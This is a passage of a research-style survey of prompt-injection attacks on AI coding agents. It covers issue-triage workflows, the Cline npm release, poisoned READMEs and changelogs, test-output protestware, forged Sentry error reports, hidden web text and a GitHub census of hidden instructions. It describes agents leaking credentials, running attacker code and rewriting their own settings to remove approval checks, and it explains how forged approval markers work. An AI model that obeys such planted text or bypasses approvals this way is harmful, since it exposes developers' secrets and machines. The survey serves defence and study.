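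Meged also attacked Anthropic's and Google's agents in those companies' own repositories. "In every case, prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism," he says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). He focused on flaws in the harness, where one component classifies an action as safe and a later component relies on that classification after it has stopped being true. For example, a command that only reads a file is safe unless the harness then publishes its output.

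The companies responded differently. Anthropic patched its action three times over about three months and paid a bounty in each round, and after each patch Meged found another way to extract secrets. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of careless work. His complaint is that paying for one bug at a time encourages a company to consider the matter closed when the underlying weakness remains. Anthropic initially told him that one of the later findings fell outside its threat model. Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10.0, after Meged had got through a configuration that its documentation recommended for handling untrusted input, and it redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. (Pillar Security, in a separate investigation, also got from a public issue on Gemini CLI to control of a Google Cloud project, as Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* recounts.)

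Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The number is better read as a count of projects that should check their workflows, because a similar configuration may not be exploitable and Novee sells security testing. Meged suggests that these projects trace everything an agent produces or can alter, and check which later stage uses it and with what permissions.

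### Cline: an unauthorized release with real victims

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, mostly on their own repositories or the vendors'. Outsiders also plant prompt injections in other people's projects. In *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*, rulestack reports 61 targeted repositories. The best-known case that affected users involves Cline, a coding agent whose command-line version developers install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

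At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone published version 2.3.0 of that package without authorization. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added installation script, which installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity noticed the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours after the bad one.

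Anyone who installed Cline from npm in between also got OpenClaw, which they hadn't asked for. The number of victims is uncertain, but Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline says that the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data, but StepSecurity calls the installation script itself malicious. The attacker could have published a much more harmful script.

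SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* is subtitled "From Prompt Injection to Unauthorized npm Publish". Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) supports a more cautious account.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, so an attacker could write an issue title that got Claude to run code of their choice. The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change code. However, it shared a cache (files that workflows store to save time) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who controlled the first workflow could plant files in the cache, and the second would load them while it had access to the publishing credentials.

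The security researcher Adnan Khan reported all this privately on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he went public on 9 February, then removed the workflows within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But somebody deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked, and eight days later a third party used it to publish version 2.3.0.

Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do with the injection, but doesn't identify a malicious issue or say when the token left Cline's systems. He does use the injection flaw to explain how the incident happened, and he credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. Somebody therefore probably used prompt injection to get in, though this isn't proven. The rest of the chain consisted of ordinary failures, and Cline's remedies are consistent with that.

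| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What Cline changed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with shell access read issues from any GitHub user | Prompt injection, with far more permission than the job needed | Removed the workflows; any replacement will be read-only and have no shell |
| The issue workflow shared a cache with the release workflow | Workflow design | Stopped using caches wherever a workflow handles publishing credentials |
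| Khan's report went unanswered for 39 days | Handling of security reports | Began setting up a formal process with deadlines |
| Somebody deleted the wrong token, and npm's management page did not list the exposed one | Credential handling | Now tests whether the old credential still works |
| A long-lived token was enough to publish a release | Credential design | Publishes only through GitHub Actions, with a record that links each release to its source |

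Cline removed the vulnerable workflows on 9 February, so anyone who stole the token through them had done so by then. If Cline had deleted the right token that day, the stolen one would have been useless. The injection flaw was gone by the time the attacker published the release. The remaining failure was that Cline hadn't deleted the right token, which could also have happened at a company with no AI in its workflows.

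The injection still mattered to the attack. Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted text in CI is equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access. If Cline hadn't given a model that access, the cache and the token would have been much harder for a stranger to reach.

### Review comments

When a developer asks an agent to "address review feedback", the comments largely define the task, so a planted instruction is harder to recognise there than in an issue.

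Suppose the developer opens a pull request with the fix for two-digit years. On a public project, a stranger can attack it without hiding any text, for example by commenting that the new code is too strict and should accept any date from the sign-in page without checking it. A human author would look at who wrote the comment and might ask why, but an agent that works through the comments one by one may make the change and report that it has dealt with all the feedback.

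Developers use agents this way. GitLab's tutorial ends with Codex helping to address the review feedback on a merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request.

There is little documented evidence of attacks through review comments. OWASP warns about them but cites no case. Trail of Bits, Orca and Levi all planted their instructions in issues, as did Meged in the attack on OpenAI's workflow. Guan used a pull request's title, an issue's title and comments, and an issue's hidden text. His attack on Gemini comes closest because the agent obeyed a stranger's comment, but it was handling an issue and nobody had asked it to carry out a reviewer's requests. None of these attacks used a comment on a line of code to redirect an agent that was revising a pull request.

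Researchers may have preferred issues because they are easier to use. Anyone can open one at any time, whereas a review comment needs an open pull request and an author who hands the feedback to an agent. The gap in the evidence is therefore a poor reason to think that agents handle review comments more safely. Review comments reach the model in much the same way as issues, and the agent has permission to edit code because the job requires it. These cases don't show how often an agent would follow a stranger's bad suggestion in a review comment.

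## How do documentation, changelogs, logs and web pages become attacks?

An issue arrives on the developer's own project, where somebody may read it. Coding agents also read text from other people's projects, package registries, running programs and the web, often without a person checking it. Developers use agents partly to avoid that reading.

### Documentation: following instructions is the job

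Suppose a developer clones an unfamiliar library and tells an agent to "set this project up". The agent opens the README, which the library's maintainers control. Most of the README's setup section is instructions to install packages, copy a configuration file and run a command, and the agent is supposed to follow them.

A harmful step is harder to spot in setup instructions than in issue #123, where the planted request was unrelated to the crash. Legitimate projects ask new users to download files, change system settings and contact outside servers, and a harmful step can look like any of these. The developer often can't tell which steps belong either, because they have never used the library.

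*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can get such a step into documentation. The attacker can publish a repository and promote it through package registries or developer forums. They can submit a pull request that adds a sentence to a popular project's documentation and hope the reviewer overlooks it. They can also alter a page that a widely used library's README links to, directly or through a chain of links.

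Agents also read documentation when they aren't setting anything up. Many installed packages include a README, and an agent may open it just to learn how to call a function.

### How often an agent followed a poisoned README

Kao and colleagues tested prompt injection through documentation using 500 README files from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, divided evenly among five programming languages. One annotator added a harmful instruction to the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others checked that the instruction was plausible for that project. The instructions were meant to send a file of private data off the user's machine.

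The main experiments used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can operate a desktop as well as a terminal. An attack succeeded only if the private data reached the researchers' outside server, so sending the wrong file counted as a failure. The success rate reached 85% in the conditions most favourable to the attacker. The programming language and the instruction's position in the README made little difference.

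The wording mattered more. Direct commands succeeded most often. Setup guides normally consist of such commands, so they stand out least in a README. Instructions that invoked the team or company policy came next, and the agent tended to treat suggestions as optional and skip them.

Kao and colleagues also varied the task and moved the instruction to documents one to five links away from the README. They tried each combination seven times. The table shows how many attempts succeeded for three of their seven tasks.

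| Planted task | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file through an application | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Copy the file to a remote server from the command line | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Email the file to somebody | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

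The agent rarely emailed a private file but usually copied it to a stranger's server, although both actions do the same damage. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email, but not file transfers, as risky.

They also recommend that agents follow at most one level of documentation links, because attacks succeeded less often when the instruction was more than two links away. Their results don't support this limit well. The attack worked about as well from the README or from one link away as it did from two, so an attacker could put the instruction within the limit. The decline at greater depths may not reflect caution, since an agent can also fail to follow a long chain of links.

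A simulation with four other models gave broadly similar results. Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model the paper calls GPT-oss20b called simulated data-leaking functions in 46–79% of cases. No data was actually sent, so these rates aren't comparable with the 85%.

Kao and colleagues also tested other agents, including OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent. OpenDevin found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the outgoing connection. Kao and colleagues call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". That description fits the model, which followed the attacker's instructions. But for a team deciding how to run an agent, the sandbox was a security control that prevented the private data from being sent.

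### Would a person have noticed?

Kao and colleagues had fifteen people at a European university each review three of the altered READMEs and asked them to mark sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 53% of the 45 reviews, they did not comment on anything abnormal, and in 40% they flagged only grammar or awkward phrasing.

The participants were mostly students with technical backgrounds, and the researchers deliberately didn't mention security. The 0% is therefore weak evidence of how a security engineer would do when looking for attacks. It is better evidence of how a developer would do when skimming a README before handing it to an agent, which is probably more common.

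A scanner built to detect prompt injection flagged 30% of the files whether or not they contained an attack, so it couldn't tell them apart. When simply asked whether a file was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained a planted instruction and none of the harmless ones, but only 30% when the instruction was behind a link. Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of detector is reliable without too many false alarms, though GPT-4o's errors here were all missed attacks.

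The 85% figure also comes from an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and has since replaced several times. In a newer test by Zhu and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.4 leaked a secret in 24.9% of setup tasks, but the attack was in build files, not READMEs. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure progress, because the agents, files and attacks all differed.

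### 0DIN: an error message supplies the next step

A README can contribute to an attack without containing anything that looks like one. In June 2026 researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe the path:

1. The attacker publishes a repository with ordinary setup notes. A developer gives Claude Code the link and asks it to get the project running.
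2. The agent installs the project's requirements and tries to use its main package. The attacker has built the package to fail until somebody initialises it, and the error message includes the command for doing so.
3. The agent runs that command as routine error recovery, which starts a setup script.
4. The script fetches a value from a DNS record and executes it. DNS is the internet's directory of addresses, and its records can also hold free text. The attacker controls this one.
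5. The fetched text opens a connection to the attacker, who can now run commands on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions.

The developer sees two lines of output, which report that the software is initialising and that the environment is ready.

Each step makes sense given the one before. Developers often come across programs that won't run until they are set up, and a good error message includes the next step. The agent responded to the error as a competent developer would have, so training it to detect suspicious requests might not have helped. It never saw the harmful text, because the script fetched and executed it without putting it in the agent's context.

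The repository contained a script that downloaded text from a stranger and ran it. The harmful commands were elsewhere, but a reviewer who opened the script could object to it without knowing what the text would be. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore overstate their case when they say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack.

A developer who followed the same setup notes by hand would also have been compromised, so the demonstration is as much about running untrusted software as about prompt injection. The agent increases the risk mainly because it can install the package, hit the error and run the script before the developer has decided whether to trust the project. The report gives no model version or success rate, so it shows only that the attack worked.

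0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch, as Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also reports. This would help, but the attacker can change the DNS record after somebody has checked it. Running the setup in an isolated environment with no credentials would protect the developer even if the check missed something.

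### Changelogs and release notes

Changelogs enter an agent's context when a project upgrades a package it depends on. A developer might ask the agent to move the project to the new version and fix whatever breaks. The agent reads the release notes to find out what changed, and here too some of the useful content is instructions, such as to rename an option or run a script that converts old files. The package's maintainers control most of this text.

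Many projects also automate their dependency updates with a service such as GitHub's Dependabot, whose pull requests often include the release notes. If a project has a CI agent that reviews pull requests, those notes enter the agent's context without anyone asking about the upgrade. A project may receive dozens of these pull requests a month, and few people read the notes for a minor release.

Some tools let changelogs influence their decisions about updates. In *dependency-update-bot* (2026), the software security company Snyk audited a set of agent instructions for updating packages and found that they direct the agent to fetch changelogs from public sites and pass them to Google's Gemini. Gemini's output can affect how risky the bot considers an update and whether it opens a pull request. A sentence in a changelog that made Gemini describe a dangerous update as routine could therefore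 weaken the check meant to catch it. Snyk rated the risk as medium and did not report an attack.

There appears to be no published case of a changelog redirecting a coding agent. One possible reason is that a malicious maintainer has little need for this attack. Anyone who can write a package's release notes can usually change its code too, and that code will run on the machines of everyone who installs it.

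That reason has exceptions. An outside contributor whose pull request title ends up in the release notes cannot publish the package. An agent may also read the notes before the project has installed the new version, so they can influence the decision to install it. A team that automates updates should treat the notes as a real risk, even though nobody has documented an attack through them.

### How outsiders' words get into logs

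Log injection is much older than language models. Programs record events in logs, which often include text from users. If a website logs failed sign-ins with the name the visitor entered, a visitor can enter a name followed by a line break and a second, invented log entry. An administrator who reads the log may believe that the invented event happened. Programmers prevent this by encoding line breaks and other special characters, so that the visitor's text stays inside a single entry.

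This fix doesn't protect agents. Encoding stops the visitor from forging an entry, but the visitor's words stay in the log, and a model can follow an instruction in the middle of a correctly formatted line. A program with no log injection flaws can therefore still pass strangers' instructions to an agent through its log.

Outsiders can get text into logs in several ways. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the name their browser reports, and the visitor can choose both. Error messages can quote form entries and the names of uploaded files. Test output for a pull request usually includes the names of the tests, which the contributor may have written. Dependencies add their own error messages and warnings.

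The agent reads all this when a developer asks it to find out why something failed. A person debugging the same failure would probably search for the first error and ignore the rest.

### jqwik: a dependency's test output

On 25 May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, released a version that, each time it ran, printed an instruction telling coding agents to delete the user's jqwik tests and code. Nesbitt (2026), in *Protestware for coding agents*, explains that jqwik's output becomes part of the test results, which an agent reads when a developer asks it to fix a failing build.

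The library also printed control characters that erase the line from an interactive terminal, so a person watching the tests would not see it. The line remains in CI logs and in the output that a harness collects for a model. A user found it in a log two days later, after Dependabot had updated the library.

The maintainer, Johannes Link, opposes generative AI and did this as a protest. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026) he writes that he never hid the change, which was public on GitHub before the release. He says he erased the line from terminals only because he didn't want to see it himself, and that he put a warning in the release notes and the user guide.

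Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) claims instead that the release notes did not mention the behaviour until after the backlash. The accounts may be compatible. Nesbitt, writing three days after the release, quotes a line in the notes that strongly discourages use with coding agents but does not tell users that the library will print an instruction to delete their work. Either way, people have little reason to read the notes when updates are automated.

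This is still an attack under Nakibly and Babo's definition, even though Link was open about it, because he tried to make other people's agents act against those people's interests. His openness also makes the case hard for security tools, because the real maintainer published the change through the normal process and a check of the package's provenance would find nothing wrong. Nesbitt adds that scanners look for things like network connections and file changes, while this code only printed a sentence.

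Nobody seems to have lost any files. Claude Code noticed the instruction and refused to follow it, according to Snyk and to the user's account in Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*. That is only one agent's response to a crude, destructive order. In his next release, Link replaced the order with milder text that told agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results. This could still do harm, because an agent that ignored failing tests might report broken code as finished.

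### Agentjacking: error reports from strangers

Many companies collect their software's errors through a monitoring service such as Sentry. A website that uses Sentry includes a public address, called a DSN, to which visitors' browsers send error reports. The DSN lets anyone submit a report but doesn't let them read the company's data. This was sensible when only people read the reports, because a stranger's report could at worst waste their time.

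In June 2026 the security company Tenet showed how attackers can exploit agents that read error reports, and named the attack Agentjacking. The attacker copies the Sentry DSN from a company's website and uses it to submit a false error. The attacker formats the text so that, when Sentry's MCP server returns it, it looks identical to Sentry's own template (The Hacker News, 2026). When a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report and runs code the attacker chose, with the developer's full permissions.

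The attacker needs no account with the company or with Sentry. The developer might never see the report, because the request covers every unresolved error and the agent fetches them itself. Sentry's MCP server, like GitHub's, is genuine and works as intended.

Tenet identified 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs in tests that ended on 17 June, and agents at more than 100 companies ran its harmless test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. All 2,388 organisations would accept a false report, which isn't a flaw in itself because DSNs are meant to be public. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many of them had an agent that read the report.

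Even so, results from agents at 100 real companies are stronger evidence than most demonstrations, since researchers usually attack projects they set up themselves. Tenet named Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex among the products that ran its code. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran it even when told to ignore such instructions. CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

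According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem, but told the researchers that it could not technically fix the cause. This is plausible, because Sentry has to accept reports from strangers' browsers and a real error can contain almost any text. The companies that connect agents to Sentry can better limit what those agents can do in response to a report.

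### When another agent passes the text on

Sentry also has its own AI agent, Seer, which investigates errors and proposes fixes. SecurityWeek describes later research by Tenet in which an attacker submitted a crafted report with a false fix, and Seer proposed the fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then executed the attacker's code.

Even if the coding agent's harness had recorded where each passage came from, it would have attributed the stranger's text to Seer, a tool the developer had chosen to use. OWASP's advice to treat one agent's output as untrusted input to another applies here, but following it strictly would remove much of Seer's value, which is that other tools can act on its analysis.

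Tenet also used poisoned logs to make Claude Code execute code and send out cloud credentials. In a laboratory test, it had one AI session attack another, revising the wording after each refusal until the target complied. Claude Code's refusal in the jqwik case is therefore only mildly reassuring. Link published a single blunt sentence, but an attacker who can test messages privately will keep revising and send only a version that worked.

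### Fetched pages

Like programmers, coding agents use the web to look up unfamiliar error messages, read reference documentation and check how other people have solved a problem. The owner of a page controls most of its text, but any visitor may contribute to a forum or wiki.

When an agent searches the web, the model writes the query, a search engine ranks the results, and the harness adds extracts from several pages to the context. A page can therefore influence the model even if the agent never opens it. An attacker can't easily outrank the official documentation of a popular library, but can more easily rank highly for an obscure error message, since very few pages may mention it.

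Reference documentation on a site the developer knows is often safer, but even official documentation may include comments from users or pages that outsiders have edited. A website can also recognise an agent's request and send it different text from what it sends to a browser, so a developer who opened the same address to check would see nothing wrong.

Some agents get documentation through a tool instead, often an MCP server that collects material on many libraries and returns the passages relevant to a question. The developer approves the server once, and the agent may then receive text from any project in the collection as output from an approved tool. The server's operator can check what goes into the collection, but the developer usually can't tell how carefully the operator does so.

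In a November 2025 demonstration, the security company PromptArmor used a web page to attack Antigravity, Google's coding environment. The developer gave the agent a link to an online guide for connecting to business software. The page contained instructions in type too small for a person to notice. The agent followed them, collecting code and credentials from the developer's project and sending both to the attacker by opening a web address in its browser.

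Two protections failed in that demonstration. A default setting should have kept the agent from reading the credentials file, but it didn't cover every tool the agent could use to read files. The browser could open only sites on a list, but the list included a service where anyone can set up an address and record what is sent to it. Trail of Bits had exploited a similar gap in Copilot's firewall.

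Many products try to prevent this by asking the developer to approve each action. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison discusses reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Rehberger describes a pattern in which a prompt injection creates a confused deputy, which can then use tools automatically. Requiring approval should prevent that automatic use. In some of the attacks, however, the injected text first got the agent to change its own configuration so that dangerous tools no longer needed approval. Reading a single page could therefore be enough to remove the developer's chance to refuse later actions. Willison noted that vendors had left many of the reported flaws unfixed at the time. A team that relies on approval should check whether its agent can still edit the settings that control it.

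## How common are instructions aimed at coding agents?

Researchers staged most of the known attacks on coding agents, so those attacks show what can happen but not how often anyone tries. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published the first large count. They searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text addressed to an AI that the site hides from people but an agent receives. They found it in 2,281 items, or 16 per million. Only 43 of these were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

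### What they searched

The largest part of the data is the title and body of every public issue and pull request opened on GitHub between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95.1 million in all. The other 47.6 million or so come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which goes back to August 2025 and adds comments and reviews. GH Archive is only a sample, and by August 2026 it held about 2% as many issues as the complete collection. Nakibly and Babo also fetched the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark, and a rough measure of popularity).

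They first searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they excluded text from repository owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of those were false positives. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English. Another 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to catch one. Programmers often write about prompt injection, and a project that blocked issues by keyword would mostly block harmless text, including some reports of security problems. An attacker can also avoid a list of phrases by using other words or another language.

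Nakibly and Babo then looked for hidden text, whatever it said:

1. Ordinary software extracted the HTML comments from each issue, pull request and comment, and discarded markers that known bots leave behind. About 4.9 million items, or 3.4%, still had hidden text.
2. A fast model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, screened these items with orders to flag anything doubtful. It flagged 34,448.
3. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, examined the flagged items again with more information, including the repository's name, and kept 13,141.
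4. A comparison with the projects' issue and pull request templates removed 7,890 items whose hidden text came entirely from a template. This left 5,251.
5. People reviewed every remaining item on GitHub and kept 2,281.

The models were poor at recognising attacks. Terra labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, and the reviewers agreed on 32 of them. The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items that Terra had classed as attempts to influence an agent's writing. A project that automatically rejected everything such a model labelled an attack would reject about thirty harmless items for each real attack. A filter with more information might do better, since Terra was given little besides the title and the hidden text.

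The reviewers could correct these false alarms but couldn't recover anything the models had missed. An attack that caused Luna to classify it as harmless, for example, would be missing from the count.

### Most hidden instructions are not attacks

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
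| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Defending against or restricting agents | 345 | 15% | A template tells contributors' agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | 2% | An issue asks the maintainers' agent to reveal its credentials |

About 40% of the items that steer an agent's writing adjust a team's own AI reviewer, usually its language, tone or format. In another 11%, the author wrote a plan for an agent and deliberately hid it from human reviewers. These plans are benign, but they make it normal in those projects for a person and an agent to read different versions of the same pull request.

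Most of the defensive text is also mundane. In the complete collection, 56% of it consisted of instructions for agents to stay out of a person's part of a pull request, and about 32% consisted of requests that they identify themselves. Only 4% consisted of traps, such as a request that any agent add robot emojis to the title, which would show maintainers that a machine had written the pull request.

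Some of the boundaries between categories are debatable. The screenpipe project asks agents to put its promotional header on every source file they create, even in other people's projects. Nakibly and Babo count this as steering what an agent writes rather than as an attack. But they define an attack as getting an agent to act against the developer's interests, and a developer who found the advertisement in their own code might reasonably say that this had happened.

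Projects give agents far more instructions openly, in rules files. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October and collected instructions from 5,998 of them, about a quarter. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine rules files, so a malicious edit to one would not appear in their figures.

### Whom the attackers chose

The average of one attack in 3.3 million items is a poor guide to the rate in any particular project, because the attackers chose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Google's repository for Gemini CLI received four between 7 March and 19 August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the numbers in that repository rose by about 7,300 over the same period.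 Attacks therefore made up very roughly one in 2,000 items there, more than a thousand times the average for GitHub.

In 24 cases, the hidden text addressed an agent that the project itself ran. Of these, 17 addressed an agent that sorts new issues, five addressed a CI agent and two addressed a code reviewer. The other 19 attacks were aimed at any agent that read them. Nine attacks named the target's real tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attacker must have read the files first.

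As Nakibly and Babo had expected, the attacks were concentrated in places where strangers can post text that the maintainers' agent will read, with thirty-nine in issues and four in pull requests. The hidden text usually followed a plausible bug report or a small correction.

| What the attacker wanted | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's secrets | 19 | A Gemini CLI bug report about special characters in API keys hid a request for the workflow's GitHub token |
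| Some other use of the agent's permissions | 16 | One account filed a bait issue in 11 of its own repositories, which asked any agent that took it up to star and follow the account |
| A false verdict from the agent | 8 | An issue on a Microsoft project told the agent that decides which issues may proceed that this one had already passed review |

One of the less technical attacks targeted a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and a coding agent implements them. One user requested a new command and, in hidden text, instructed the agent to make the command also give that user a million points and not to mention this during review. The only technical knowledge the attacker needed was how to hide a sentence. The attack is close to the example of issue #123.

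The bait issues make up a quarter of all the attacks, and one person filed them all on the same day. Without them, the rate would be about one in 4.5 million. Some of the other attacks may be security research. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo excluded tests that were clearly labelled and harmless, but counted these six because the services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell research from a real attack. The attackers' accounts were mostly well established, with a median age of 2.8 years among those that still existed, so a project that distrusted only new accounts would have missed nearly all of them.

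On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden instructions intact. Someone had edited one, and eight were gone. Seven of those eight were bait issues whose owner had deleted the repositories. Microsoft's wassette, the only targeted project to remove an attack, had removed the other. Maintainers had closed some of the remaining issues, which marks them as finished but leaves the text in place. An agent can still read that text if it searches old issues for duplicates or if a developer points it to the thread.

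### Attacks in READMEs

Of the two million popular repositories, 107 had a README with hidden text for an AI. The hidden text steered what an agent would write in 80 of them, was defensive in 23 and was an attack in four. Those four contain only two different attacks, because each appears in both a repository and a renamed copy of it.

The first instruction was for any language model that read it to buy a particular digital token. The project's lead developer had added it in encoded form. The second, in a repository for a vision-and-language model, was for coding agents to carry out the entire download and training procedure without asking the user to confirm anything. It counts as an attack because it would remove the user's chance to object, even though its author may only have wanted to spare users some clicking.

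Because attackers might prefer obscure repositories, the researchers also examined 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026. They found no attacks in them.

These low figures are less reassuring than they look. The READMEs that Kao and colleagues altered had the harmful step in plain sight, and the README in the 0DIN demonstration was harmless in itself, so a search for hidden text would have found neither attack. The figures do suggest that few maintainers are hiding attacks on their own visitors.

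### Markers that anyone can type

In the largest category, which Nakibly and Babo had not expected, projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. Issue comments are convenient for this because every agent on the project can already read and write them. In one system, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden comment, then waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. If two agents have claimed the issue, the earlier claim wins.

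Markers for a project's own agents account for most of the recent growth in hidden text. Findings of all kinds rose from 7.0 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 15.4 in September. Over the same months, these markers rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million, and the number of projects using them rose from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Five projects account for 56% of the markers, and the typical repository that uses them has one star.

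A marker is only text in a public thread, so a stranger can forge it. Suppose a project's review agent records its approval in a hidden comment, and a script merges any pull request with such a comment. A stranger can open the source of an earlier thread, copy the approval comment and post it on their own pull request. If the script checks only the text, it will merge the stranger's code without any model having misread anything. The attack fails if the script also checks which account posted the marker.

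Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in ten projects, that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the software that reads these markers checks who wrote them, so some or all of the projects may be safe. They also found no attack that copied a project's real marker. In the closest case, an attacker told Microsoft's agent that an issue had already passed review, but invented the format of the note.

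### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks on five models. They gave each model the title and source of each item, a short system prompt suited to the kind of agent under attack, and four tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were mock-ups that only recorded calls, so the replays did not touch any live system. Each model responded to each item twice, once with the hidden text present and once with all HTML comments removed, for a total of 430 responses.

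| Model | Carried out the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight of the attacks (19%), one of them only in part. It followed four of the 19 that sought secrets and four of the eight that sought a false verdict. An instruction to apply a particular label may be harder to refuse because applying labels is the agent's job. Seven of the eight attacks it obeyed targeted agents that sort issues. A small, cheap model is the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, so the projects most exposed to these attacks may also use the kind of model most likely to obey them.

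Opus resisted by returning nothing in half of its runs, which protects the project's secrets but leaves the issue unsorted. It also returned nothing in six runs without the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible part. An attacker who can't redirect such an agent may still be able to stop it from working.

A model that scored zero out of 43 could still obey some attacks. If the attacks were independent, a model that obeyed 7% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of obeying none of them. They weren't independent, because 11 were the same bait issue. An attacker can also try more than once. Because each model gave only one response, the replay tested only the first step of longer attacks. The projects' real prompts and harnesses might have made the models safer or less safe.

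No model carried out an attack once the HTML comments were removed. The design made this almost certain, because the instructions were in the comments, and a response counted as obedience only if the same model did not do the same thing without them. The result confirms that removing comments stops attacks that depend on them, but it is not evidence about visible instructions. The same filter would also disable the markers and reviewer settings that projects rely on.

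### What the count leaves out

The census covers only one way of attacking an agent. It would have missed the instructions for Anthropic's agent that Guan put in the visible title of a pull request, and the instruction that the jqwik library printed in test output. It also leaves out instructions in code, commit messages and the visible part of an issue. The 43 attacks are therefore a minimum for GitHub, and nobody knows how many more a search for visible instructions would find.

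The census contains no attacks in comments or reviews, but this is weak evidence about how often strangers target an agent that is working through review feedback. The complete collection didn't include comments, and GH Archive held only a small sample of them.

The census also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. For most of the 43, it is unclear whether an agent read the text, what permissions the agent had or whether it did anything as a result.

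### The open web

Coding agents also fetch web pages, but the available counts of injections on web pages are less specific to these agents. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Including additional cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

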